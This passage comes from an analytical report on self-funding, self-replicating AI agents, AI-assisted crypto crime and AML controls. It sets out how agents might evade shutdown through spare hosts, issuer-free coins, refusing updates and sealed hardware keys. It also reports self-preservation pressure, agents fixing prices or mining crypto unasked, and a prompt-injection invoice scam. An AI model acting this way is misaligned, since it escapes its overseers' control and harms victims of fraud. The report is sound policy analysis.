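A successful agent can create a "child". It rents another server, sends money to the child's wallet, writes the child's first instructions and starts it. The child then has to cover its own costs. The documentation doesn't set a minimum balance for the parent or an amount for the child, so a parent that misjudges its finances could presumably run out of money.

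An Automaton can also rewrite its own code, except for a short "constitution" that it passes on to every child. The constitution forbids harm and fraud, limits the agent to honest work that others choose to pay for, and requires it to accept "death" rather than break the rule against harm. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) argued that only an outside audit could show whether Automaton's safeguards withstand prompt injection.

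### What running copies have earned

Within days of the launch, Automaton had more than 18,000 registered agents, according to *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment* (Nancy, 2026). An agent doesn't have to earn anything to be registered, and one person can register many.

Wen's account suggests that the agents depended on a subsidy. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen described adding server credits $1,000 at a time, watching agents use them up within minutes, and reaching the limit on personal credit cards. Split equally among 18,000 agents, $1,000 is less than six cents each.

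Wen was vague about which ways of earning worked, on the grounds that a profitable agent has no reason to reveal its method to competitors. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with no evidence of profit. Wen could have published one successful agent's wallet address so that anyone could check its income, although the payments might also have given clues to the method. Wen expects most of the agents to fail and a few to do very well.

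Some people tried to make money from Automaton's fame. Nancy reports that its followers launched a token called CONWAY, whose total market value briefly exceeded $11 million before falling sharply. The token's promoters said that part of the trading fees would go to Wen. No Automaton earned any of this money from customers.

Tokens also supported an earlier experiment, Spore.fun, which began in 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how Spore.fun's agents launched tokens to pay their own running costs and bred successors, and how only some survived. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such agents depend on this one source of income, so a change in a platform's rules can ruin them.

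Lobstar Wilde may have come closest to having enough money of its own. Its wallet reportedly held $300,000 in cryptocurrency, which would have covered costs of $20 a day for 41 years if its developer could have exchanged it all for dollars. But the agent got a lot of publicity when it gave away its coins by mistake, and few agents can attract as much.

Reports of ordinary sales involve much smaller sums. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents per post, so the agent lost money if each one cost more than that to write and publish. An account on the programming site DEV Community, noopy420, describes a month in which 26 articles drew one business enquiry and 15 views, 14 of them on just two articles.

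### A thousand sales a day

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that can keep itself running without continuing human help. They describe four levels of independence:

- At level 1, a person pays for everything the agent uses.
- At level 2, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular server or account.
- At level 3, it can copy itself to new servers, so losing one doesn't end its operation.
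- At level 4, it can also change its methods and code as markets and platforms change.

To reach level 2, an agent must have expected revenue at least equal to the cost of its model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. For example, an agent that costs $20 a day to run and sells a service for 2 cents needs 1,000 sales a day to break even. If it starts with $200 and sells nothing, it runs out of money in ten days. If it makes 500 sales a day, it loses $10 a day and runs out in 20 days.

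A cost of $20 a day is plausible. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour, or $24 for a full day, to run an agent on MiniMax M2.5, a cheap Chinese model.

But 1,000 sales would be enough only if each sale added no costs. If the agent pays a facilitator 0.1 cents and spends 0.4 cents on model calls for each sale, it keeps 1.5 cents per sale and needs 1,334 sales a day. The median x402 seller in Coinbase's catalogue had taken in $3.96 over its lifetime, enough to run this agent for less than five hours.

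An agent could instead do a few larger jobs, but its income would then be less predictable. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance each day of landing a job that pays $200. Its average income is $20 a day, so it meets the break-even condition. But if it starts with $200, it has a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of finding no work in the first ten days and running out of money. An agent therefore needs savings as well as a high enough average income, and Qu and colleagues also call for a reserve.

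Automaton's spending tiers can keep the agent running longer. If it switches to a cheaper setup costing $5 a day when it has $50 left, its $200 lasts 17.5 days without sales. It would then need only 250 sales a day to break even, but it would have to find those customers with a weaker model.

### What is still missing

Qu and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. They first cited low scores on the Remote Labor Index, but those scores date from 2025 and are now their weakest evidence.

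Their other points are less outdated. Few tests measure both what an agent earns and what it spends. An agent that uses $40 of model calls to finish a $30 job would pass a test of its work but lose $10. Small errors can also build up over a long job because the model relies on its own earlier output. When an agent changes its own code or instructions to fix one problem, it may break something that used to work.

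They reject the argument that these difficulties rule out self-funding agents. An agent needs only one profitable niche, and falling model prices make more niches viable. This is reasonable, but other agents can enter the same niche. If a competitor with the same model sells the 2-cent service for 1 cent, the first agent has to match the price and double its sales, or find something else to sell.

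### What it costs to make copies

For level 3, Qu and colleagues also require new working copies to appear faster than hosts or authorities shut old ones down. If a typical copy of the $20-a-day agent survives for ten days, it has to start at least one replacement in that time. If a replacement needs $200 of starting money, this adds $20 a day, so each copy has to make 2,000 sales a day instead of 1,000. The extra cost would be lower if the old copy's wallet survived and could fund the new one.

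The most detailed test of such a system used fixed rules instead of a language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server holds a bitcoin wallet. Every 12 hours, it extends its lease, pays for a child server or does nothing. When it has less than two days left and can't pay for more, it sends its remaining money to the richest server it can find.

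To keep a parent from overspending, a typical server can create a child only if the parent can still run for 90 days afterwards. The parent pays for the child's first 30 days, then gives the child 40% of the money left in its own wallet. For example, a parent that can run for 200 days, 30 of them prepaid, has 170 days' worth of money in its wallet. Paying for the child's lease leaves 140 days' worth, of which the child gets 56. The child can then run for 86 days and the parent for 114, which satisfies the rule.

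Copies help an agent survive a shutdown, but they use up its savings faster. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real server code with a simulated hosting company and a private copy of the bitcoin network. They started one server with €10,000 and no income. It grew into a fleet of 33 within 25 simulated days, and the last server expired on day 153. A single server cost €3.27 a day, so the same money could have kept one running for more than eight years.

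In another run, the fleet received simulated income and kept about 40 to 80 servers running for most of 510 days. But the researchers had set the income at ten times the rent, partly because the test network lost about half of the payments. The run shows the copying software works when money is plentiful, but not whether real customers would pay enough. The fleet's storage cost about €241 per terabyte per month, roughly ten times the price of ordinary cloud storage.

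The servers also passed on, with small random changes, a "caution" setting that determined how much money a parent had to keep. While income was coming in, the less cautious servers had about 50% more children. They didn't die more often when income stopped, perhaps because the pauses were short. If self-funding agents ever spread this way, the ones that copy themselves soonest could become the most common, at least while money is easy to earn.

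Qu and colleagues describe copies that keep all their earnings in separate wallets, copies that share one wallet with the developer, and copies that pay the developer part of any surplus. They expect the two arrangements that involve the developer to appear first because developers profit from them. With a shared wallet, the developer could also stop the whole family of agents by withdrawing the money.

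### The warning about unstoppable agents

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, perhaps to do harm, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restricted environment and copy itself elsewhere. Either kind could have a cryptocurrency wallet and social media accounts to help it persist.

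They are concerned partly because the necessary skills have improved quickly. They cite measurements by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of tasks agents can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also cite tests by Pan and colleagues in which existing models created separate, running copies of themselves on the same machine.

An agent that copies itself on one machine can still be stopped, because the machine's owner can switch off both copies. Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that copying onto outside servers "remains out of reach", but they relied on the 2025 replication tests, which are too old to rule out such copying today. Still, they don't report a real case in which people tried and failed to shut down an agent.

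They also explain that an agent might resist being shut down without any malicious instruction, because having more resources and continuing to run help with almost any goal, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Automaton makes this pressure explicit by instructing the model that it will stop existing if it can't pay. Wu Shuo Blockchain raises the same concern about tying an agent's survival to its balance.

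Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects to making agents self-supporting. In a reply to Wen quoted by ForkLog, he argued that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world. If people check an agent less often, it can go on doing something useless or harmful for longer. Buterin thinks this usually produces low-quality content today and would become dangerous with more powerful AI.

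### Who can still stop a self-funding agent

A wallet lets an agent make payments without asking anyone, but it doesn't keep the agent's server running. Allen and colleagues call such payments automation and warn against confusing automation with independence from human control.

Automaton depends heavily on Wen's company. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* explains that anyone can copy the agent's code, but Conway keeps the code of its cloud service private. The agent sends its model requests to a Conway server, which holds the access keys for the AI companies and forwards the requests to them. If one of those companies closed Conway's account, every agent using that company's models through Conway would lose access at once. Buterin therefore argues that an agent relying on OpenAI or Anthropic isn't really sovereign.

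People can also intervene through software updates. Every EternalSeedBox server checks an online code repository each minute and installs any new version without verifying who wrote it. Anyone who controls the repository, including a thief with the right password, can change or stop the whole fleet.

| Who can intervene | What they can do | How an agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Refuse the agent's requests | Buy from another provider |
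| Hosting company | Shut down the server | Keep copies with other hosts |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the agent's coins | Hold a cryptocurrency without an issuer |
| Whoever controls the agent's code updates | Release a version that stops the agent | Stop accepting updates |

These workarounds all have drawbacks. Spare copies cost money, currencies without an issuer fluctuate in price, and an agent that refuses updates won't receive fixes for security flaws. EternalSeedBox also depends on one hosting marketplace, so an outage there would prevent all its servers from renewing their leases.

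Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't prevent them entirely. That seems right in principle, since an agent needs only one willing host and one willing model seller at a time. In practice, it also has to keep finding customers as it moves between hosts.

### What open-weight models change

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or cut off a particular user. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or sell access to it. Conway Cloud's list of models includes one with public weights, Kimi K2.5. An agent that runs on such a model can switch to another seller if the first refuses to serve it.

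An agent using an open-weight model still needs someone else's chips to run it. Suppose a server powerful enough for a strong model costs $10 an hour. The agent would need 12,000 sales a day at 2 cents each to cover the $240 daily bill, before any other costs. Buying individual calls from a company that shares its chips among many customers would usually be cheaper. That company could also refuse the agent's requests, but the agent could try many other sellers.

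Some networks sell computing to anyone who pays, without requiring an account. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes agents that use these networks together with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer's hardware. An agent can create its wallet key inside the sealed area, so that neither the machine's owner nor the agent's developer can read the key or sign payments with it. The paper concludes that no human can "reach in and stop" such an agent.

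This conclusion is too strong. The sealed area protects the agent's secrets but doesn't guarantee that the machine will stay on. Allen and colleagues note that the machine's operator can interrupt the program and even return it to an earlier state. But the sealed area may make it harder for the operator to discover that the program is a harmful agent, and so make the operator less likely to switch it off.

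If an agent runs on a closed model, the model's developer may be able to stop it everywhere by refusing its requests. Stopping an agent that runs on an open-weight model across many small hosts would require people to identify each copy and persuade its host to shut it down, perhaps in several countries, before the agent could pay for another copy. The agent would still have to pay its hosts, but they could not easily tell whether the money came from customers or from fraud.

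## What do these capabilities change about financial crime?

So far, AI has changed how criminals deceive people much more than how they move money. Scammers use it widely to write messages, make fake videos and hold conversations. Investigators have seen much less of it in laundering, where ordinary software already moves stolen cryptocurrency in seconds. Agents have improved fastest at stealing from smart contracts, though most of the evidence for this comes from simulations.

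### Which crimes each capability could assist

| Capability | Crime it could assist | Likely effect | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning | Fraud and theft | Cheaper deception; more flaws found in smart contracts | Documented for fraud, mostly simulated for contracts |
| Holding funds | Layering | Faster and more varied transfers | Few signs of it |
| Obtaining computing | Scam websites and servers | Quicker replacement of sites that hosts shut down | Products that would permit it |
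| Delegating | Larger versions of the same crimes | More victims or targets for each criminal | A few documented cases |

Delegating work to AI agents can make a crime larger without making its methods more sophisticated. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) describes single scammers who hold hundreds of conversations at once, which used to take a team. Suppose a scam takes $500 from one in every 1,000 people contacted. If each conversation costs $1 in labor, the scammer spends $1,000 to steal $500. If a model holds the conversations for 5 cents each, the scammer spends $50 and keeps $450. Some frauds that were not worth attempting before therefore become profitable. Large scam compounds still rely on trafficked workers, however, according to TRM Labs.

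An agent that can buy computing can more easily keep a scam running. Hosting companies take down fraudulent websites when they learn about them, but an agent that can rent a server in under a minute could soon put a copy online elsewhere. If the agent pays through somebody's Stripe account, investigators have a customer to look for, but if it pays with stablecoins, they may have only a wallet address.

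### Is this a new kind of harm?

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents access to cryptocurrency creates new kinds of harm as well as increasing existing ones. In their main example, a person tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, paying early investors with later investors' money.

Their argument starts from four properties of blockchains. No bank or government can easily halt a transaction, nobody can reverse one, addresses don't carry names, and contracts pay automatically, so strangers can deal with each other without trust. They derive three new "vectors" of harm from these properties:

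- **Autonomy:** People may be unable to stop what the agent has started. The pyramid scheme could go on attracting victims after someone had shut down the agent that wrote it.
- **Anonymity:** Investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to a particular agent, or even to tell whether an agent or a person created it.
- **Automaticity:** The agent could recruit accomplices more easily, because a contract can guarantee their payment. Honest suppliers might also help without knowing that their customer is a harmful agent.

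Marino and Juels argue that the harm from AI agents is new because it combines the agents' traits with the properties of blockchains. They say agents can operate at great scale, make mistakes, pursue goals their developers didn't intend and gather money as a step towards something else. This is their response to the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator.

The reply is only partly convincing. If a human fraudster published the same pyramid scheme, the contract would be just as hard to remove and its author just as hard to trace, and the fraudster could pay accomplices through the same kind of contract. But in the example, nobody decided to commit fraud. The argument is therefore stronger for crimes that no person intended than for crimes in which people use agents as tools.

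Marino and Juels also accept that the four properties have gaps, including stablecoin freezes, identity checks at exchanges and contracts with a built-in off switch. Freezes are especially relevant to agents because they mostly pay in stablecoins.

### What a language model adds to a script

A short script can split a stolen balance among fifty addresses in seconds without a language model, and services that exchange one coin for another or move coins between blockchains are already automatic. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* warns that an agent could also choose its route according to market conditions and vary the size of its transfers. But ordinary software can compare prices and vary amounts, and TRM Labs accepts that plain scripts already remove much of the manual work.

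Using a model may even make this part of laundering less reliable. If the model has a 0.5% chance of making a mistake on each transfer, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 transfers is 63% (1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>). A tested script would repeat the same steps correctly each time.

As of its August 2026 report, TRM Labs had not yet observed AI being used to launder ransoms on-chain, probably because existing tools do the job well. This is useful evidence against such use, but it can't rule it out, because a model's transfers look the same on-chain as a script's.

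Older software still moves the coins when criminals launder cryptocurrency. AI models are more useful where laundering involves documents, faces and conversation, mainly at the off-ramps, where criminals convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. TRM Labs has seen criminal services that use AI to forge identity documents and to defeat the video checks that exchanges use to confirm a customer is a real person. Some also offer to help recover funds that an exchange has frozen.

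In its *Money laundering update 2026*, published in May 2026, Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, reports that criminals are increasingly using AI to invent identities, fake documents and launder the proceeds of scams. Several contributors to the update thought AI could reduce criminals' need for the professionals who traditionally help them launder money. AUSTRAC's chief executive said technology was in some cases automating laundering techniques that people used to carry out by hand.

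AUSTRAC and TRM Labs may both be right. AUSTRAC covers cash businesses, shell companies and false trade as well as cryptocurrency, and much of that laundering still requires plausible paperwork. TRM Labs' finding concerns ransoms already on a blockchain. AUSTRAC bases its assessment on intelligence and on what government agencies and companies told it. The assessment doesn't count cases, so it doesn't show how common these uses are.

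Mao and colleagues also raise the possibility that criminals could pass money through a chain of agents to hide who ultimately owns it. The transfers would still be public, but the chain could make it harder to establish who gave the instructions, especially if the agents ran on servers in several countries.

### Stealing from smart contracts

Researchers can use smart contracts to measure an agent's hacking ability in money, because the contracts hold funds directly, their code is usually public, and a simulation can calculate how much a thief would have taken. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS, built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves had attacked since 2020.

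For each contract, an agent received its code and a private copy of the blockchain from around the time of the real attack. The agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that exploited it for profit. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together succeeded on 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

Because the models may have read about many of these attacks in training, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them for up to $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts.

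A real thief doesn't know in advance which contracts have flaws. To measure the cost of searching, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 another 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw.

That profit depended on finding both flaws. One was worth about $2,500, so an agent that found only that one would have lost nearly $1,000. The simulation also had no competitors. In reality, an attacker independently exploited the other flaw four days after the agent found it, taking about $1,000. A well-meaning hacker rescued the money exposed by the $2,500 flaw and returned it to its owners.

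But searching is getting cheaper. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. If the whole search also became 70% cheaper, it would cost about $1,040 and the profit would rise from $218 to about $2,650.

Later models also steal much more in simulation. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models on contracts from 12 attacks reported after January 1, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the simulated takings of Anthropic's models have doubled about every three weeks since Opus 4.5. With so few contracts, however, exploiting one more can add millions to a model's total, so the trend in dollars exaggerates the steady growth in skill.

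*CyberChainBench* (2026) used a larger set of 200 cases, with the models' safety filters switched off where possible. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million and Claude Opus 4.7 took $45.5 million. The agents typically spent many steps studying a contract without profit. Once they understood the flaw, often after a small trial transaction, they took most of the money within a few more steps, so a person watching the contract's balance would have had little warning.

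However, when *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026, none completed a profitable theft in any of 110 pairings of an agent with an attack. The best agent did identify 65% of the flaws.

| Test | Contracts or attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, attacks after training | 34 | 19 exploited, up to $4.6 million |
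| Xiao and colleagues, no known flaws | 2,849 | Two new flaws, $3,694 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 | All exploited by the best model, $35 million |
| *CyberChainBench* | 200 | $57.4 million for the best model |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 | No completed thefts |

Much of the difference is probably due to how much help the agents received. SCONE-bench gave agents information about each contract's balances and a starting fund of a million coins. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed. The models they tested also dated from February 2026 or earlier, so their result is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now. Zhou works for BlockSec, a security company with a commercial interest in the conclusion that human experts are still necessary.

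Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which hints from people raised an agent's success rate on an easier test from 65% to 96%. A skilled criminal working with an agent may therefore be a greater threat than an agent alone.

Real thefts have become more frequent. TRM Labs counted 201 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, and thinks AI contributed to the increase by making flaws in smart contracts easier to find. But 4% of the hacks accounted for about 75% of the losses. In the two largest, which together took about $577 million, the attackers got in by deceiving people. TRM Labs has no evidence that AI wrote the code behind the year's biggest thefts.

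### What criminals have done with agents

AI companies and security firms have documented a few cases in which an agent carried out most of a crime. Anthropic disclosed one in which a criminal used its programming agent, Claude Code, for almost every stage of stealing data from at least 17 organisations and extorting money from them. TRM Labs reports that the demands sometimes exceeded $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Anthropic also found someone selling ready-made ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200.

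In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it called the first ransomware attack run by an agent. After the initial break-in, the agent stole passwords, moved through the victim's network and encrypted files without a person directing the technical work. But the victim had no reliable way to pay, so the attack could do damage without earning anything. This weakness may not last, because collecting payments is routine administrative work and agents elsewhere already manage wallets and customer accounts.

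Google's threat researchers have reported a prototype of malicious software that rewrites its own code to avoid detection. They also believe one attacker used AI to help exploit a previously unknown software flaw.

These reports show that such crimes are possible, but not how common they are. An AI company can report only the misuse it detects on its own models, so it will miss a criminal who runs an open-weight model privately. Companies also have more reason to publish a dramatic case than a failed attempt.

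Peer-reviewed research summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* found that criminals were experimenting with AI but gaining little from it in their own work. The researchers considered poorly secured agents at legitimate companies a more pressing danger. Their findings predate JadePuffer, but they help balance reports from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe.

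### What the crime figures count

In the 2024–25 financial year, the City of London Police, which leads Britain's response to fraud, counted 193 reports in which victims identified AI as a factor. In 2025–26 it counted 956, an increase of 395%. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, gives the increase as 370%, citing the full assessment, which may use a slightly different count.

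The true number of cases is probably higher than reported, because many victims can't tell that a voice or video is fake. But the growth may be overstated, because the new Report Fraud service replaced an unpopular older one during the year. The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* reports that police attributed part of a similar jump in account hacking to better recording. The £9.6 million in losses linked to AI was about 0.3% of the £3.2 billion that victims reported losing to fraud that year.

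TRM Labs found that mentions of AI in scam reports had grown about 25-fold since 2022, but many came from victims who had asked a tool such as ChatGPT whether something was a scam. Reports of scammers using AI grew about 13-fold.

TRM Labs' adoption index, which is meant to summarise AI's role in cryptocurrency crime as a whole, rose from 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. The company scores scams, hacking, ransomware and drug trafficking on how often AI is involved, how many stages of the crime it is used in, and how advanced its use is. Where the company can't measure these directly, its experts choose the score.

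A type of crime can score 54 on the index even if criminals rarely use AI to commit it. For example, it could score 10 for how often AI is involved, 80 for the stages AI is used in and 72 for how advanced the AI is, which average to 54 with equal weights. The score is therefore not the percentage of cases that involve AI. The index is better as a record of where criminals have begun to use AI than as a measure of how much crime AI causes.

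Almost all of these figures concern AI used to deceive people. In the British reports, the most common AI-enabled crime was investment fraud, often with a fake video of a trusted public figure. The victims sent the money themselves, so the scammers didn't need an agent with a wallet. A rise in such reports therefore isn't evidence that agents are moving more criminal money.

### How agents' payments compare with crypto crime

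TRM Labs reports in *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* that illicit entities received $158 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That is about 3,000 times the total of $52.7 million in x402 settlements that Hodge counted over roughly 16 months. The 2025 theft of $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit was about 28 times that total.

The $158 billion is the value that arrived at addresses TRM Labs linked to illicit entities, including those under sanctions, so it covers more than stolen money. A single network for evading sanctions on Russia accounted for at least $39 billion in activity, according to TRM Labs. New sanctions and better identification of addresses helped raise the total, and TRM Labs also changed its method. While the total rose, illicit activity fell from 1.3% to 1.2% of the transactions TRM Labs could attribute.

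Other estimates of criminal flows differ widely. The US Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory* quotes estimates for Chinese money-laundering networks of more than $16 billion in 2025 from Chainalysis and more than $100 billion from TRM Labs. Even at the lower estimate, about $44 million a day, these networks handled as much money in 29 hours as x402 did in 16 months.

The comparison suggests that x402 is not a major route for laundering. But crime by agents could exceed the x402 total, because an agent with a wallet can send stolen money directly to another address without using x402. An agent can also help steal money it never handles, for instance by persuading a victim to make a bank transfer.

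The $158 billion doesn't separate out agents' transfers either, so nobody can work out agents' share of financial crime from these totals.

### Crimes against agents

An agent that controls money is also a target, as the theft of about $100,000 in ether from AIXBT showed. RUSI gives the example of a small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. Without having to deceive the owner, a fraudster emails an invoice containing a prompt injection that makes the agent pay the fraudster's account.

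This example is hypothetical, but fraudsters have already reached shoppers through AI recommendations. After the shoe company Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters set up copies of it. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT included some of these copies in its answers to shopping questions. A shopper who followed the recommendation could still notice something wrong before paying, but would not have that chance if an agent completed the purchase.

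Fraud against agents could also spread differently from fraud against people, because many companies may use the same agent with the same weakness, whereas a phone scammer has to convince each victim separately. If 1,000 businesses used the same agent, each received one false £900 invoice, and the agent paid 30% of them, the businesses would lose £270,000 in total.

For now, few people shop this way, which limits the number of potential victims. The British department store John Lewis said that searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to RUSI.

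### Agents that break the law unasked

An agent may also break the law while trying to do a lawful job. Suppose a company tells its agent to send $50,000 abroad as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest service is run by a sanctioned business. The agent might choose it because nobody told it to check for sanctions. TRM Labs distinguishes this kind of accident from deliberate laundering and attacks on an agent.

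Some breaches would be less obvious. Mao and colleagues point out that agents handling transactions at scale could amount to an unregistered money services business (the US legal category for companies that transmit or exchange money). Each transfer might be harmless even if the activity as a whole required registration.

In these cases, an agent overlooks a rule, but an agent might also understand a rule and break it because that helps with its task. Agents fixed prices in Andon Labs' simulated businesses, and the Alibaba-linked agent ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency on real computers. Neither case is close to the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine, which would require an agent to plan a fraud, publish it and attract victims.

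Agents' and people's transactions look alike on a blockchain, so it would be difficult to tell how often such crimes happen and, as Marino and Juels note, how much prevention is needed. TRM Labs explains that software can't form criminal intent, so even when investigators identify an agent, they have to look for the people who deployed it, controlled it or profited from it. If the agent acted without being told to, those people may have been careless but not have intended any crime.

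## Which controls still work when software makes the payment?

Most anti-money-laundering duties fall on companies that hold or exchange other people's money. These companies have to verify who their customers are, whether a person or an agent gives the instructions. But if an agent and a seller each hold their own keys, the agent can pay without one of these companies handling the money. The strongest checks therefore come before the money reaches the agent and when somebody tries to turn it back into dollars.

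### From the exchange to the bank

Suppose a company buys $500 of USDC on an exchange and moves it to its agent's wallet. The agent pays $20 through x402 to a fraudulent data seller. The seller sends the coins to a second exchange, sells them and withdraws the dollars to a bank account.

| Company involved | Whom it can identify | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| First exchange | The company that bought the coins | The purchase, or the transfer to the agent's wallet |
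| Wallet provider, if it holds the key | Its customer | Any payment, by refusing to sign |
| Facilitator | Often only two addresses | Its own handling of the payment |
| Stablecoin issuer | People who buy coins from it or redeem them directly | Further movement of the coins, by freezing an address |
| Cloud host | The account holder, if there is an account | The agent's server, but not its coins |
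| Second exchange | The seller, or somebody posing as the seller | The sale of the coins, or the withdrawal of dollars |
| Bank | The account holder | The transfer of dollars |

The x402 payment settles within seconds, so a victim who notices the fraud an hour later can't stop it. The second exchange may still have time to act because the seller has to sell the coins before withdrawing the money. Banks can add a longer delay, and British payment firms may hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026).

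None of these companies sees every step. The first exchange knows who funded the agent but not what the agent bought, while the bank sees only dollars arriving from an exchange. Investigators have to combine several companies' records with the public blockchain.

### Which companies the law covers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for businesses that exchange, transfer or hold cryptocurrency for other people. These businesses must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. They must also follow the travel rule, which FATF (2026) describes as a duty to obtain, keep and pass on details of the payer and the recipient. For example, when one exchange sends a customer's coins to another, it also sends the customer's name.

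In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions had passed travel-rule laws. But 55 of those 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action over the rule.

The United States regulates money transmitters, businesses that accept money or something of equivalent value from one person and send it to another person or place. No minimum amount applies, according to National Law Review's *MSB Compliance*, so a company that forwards one-cent payments can qualify. The category also includes businesses that transmit cryptocurrency, since FinCEN applies the same test whatever technology moves the money, according to Hunton's *New FinCEN Guidance on Virtual Currency*.

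A company whose agent spends the company's own coins on data is an ordinary user, not a money transmitter. A wallet provider that holds customers' coins and sends them on request probably is a money transmitter. The x402 facilitator is harder to classify. It submits the buyer's signed message but never holds the money, which suggests that it isn't a transmitter, but the answer also depends on facts such as who controls the payment instructions. If a facilitator started taking deposits from buyers and paying sellers out of them, its argument that it isn't a transmitter would be much weaker.

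The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) requires crypto-asset service providers to have a license, and a separate regulation applies the travel rule to them. The United Kingdom requires cryptocurrency exchanges and companies that hold customers' keys to register under its money-laundering rules. A broader British regime will start in October 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

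| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the travel rule applies | From $3,000 | At any amount | At any amount, with extra details for some cross-border transfers from €1,000 |
| When a customer sends coins to a self-held wallet | No special federal rule | The provider records details and, above €1,000, checks whether the customer controls the wallet | The provider asks for details if it judges the risk high enough |

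### What self-held wallets leave out

FATF calls direct transfers between self-held wallets a structural gap, because no business has a duty to report suspicious ones. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these transfers, 58 rated it high. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect data on how many of these transfers take place.

In 2020 the US agency FinCEN proposed a partial remedy that would have required banks and money services businesses to keep records of transfers above $3,000 to or from self-held wallets. For transfers totaling more than $10,000 within 24 hours, they would also have had to verify identities and file a report. FinCEN withdrew the proposal on October 5, 2026, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules*. One difficulty was that the institutions would have had to collect information about people who were not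 their customers.

The proposal would not have applied to the x402 payment in the example, because no bank or money services business holds the money at that point. It would have applied at the two exchanges, which already know their own customers.

FinCEN also withdrew a 2023 proposal on "mixing", the practice of obscuring where coins came from. The proposal's definition included single-use wallets, so giving each sub-agent a new wallet might have counted as mixing, even if a company did it only to limit losses.

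Decentralised finance leaves a similar gap, since an agent can trade there without opening an account. FATF's standards still apply if a person or company controls the service in practice. But only four jurisdictions told FATF that they require such services to be licensed or registered, and only two had licensed or registered any.

### Freezing the coins

A stablecoin issuer can freeze coins even when both wallets are self-held, because the issuer controls the coins' smart contract. When the issuer adds an address to the contract's blocklist, the contract blocks transfers from that address. For agents, this power is unusually concentrated. Hodge found that USDC made up 99.6% of the value settled through x402 on the three blockchains studied.

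American law may soon require issuers to have this power. In April 2026, FinCEN and OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, proposed rules for stablecoin issuers under the GENIUS Act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that issuers would need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions. These duties would extend to coins that people trade among themselves, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

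Identity checks would cover far fewer people. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* explains that they would generally apply only to customers who deal directly with the issuer. An agent that received its USDC from another wallet would not be one of them, so the issuer could freeze the agent's coins without knowing whose agent it was.

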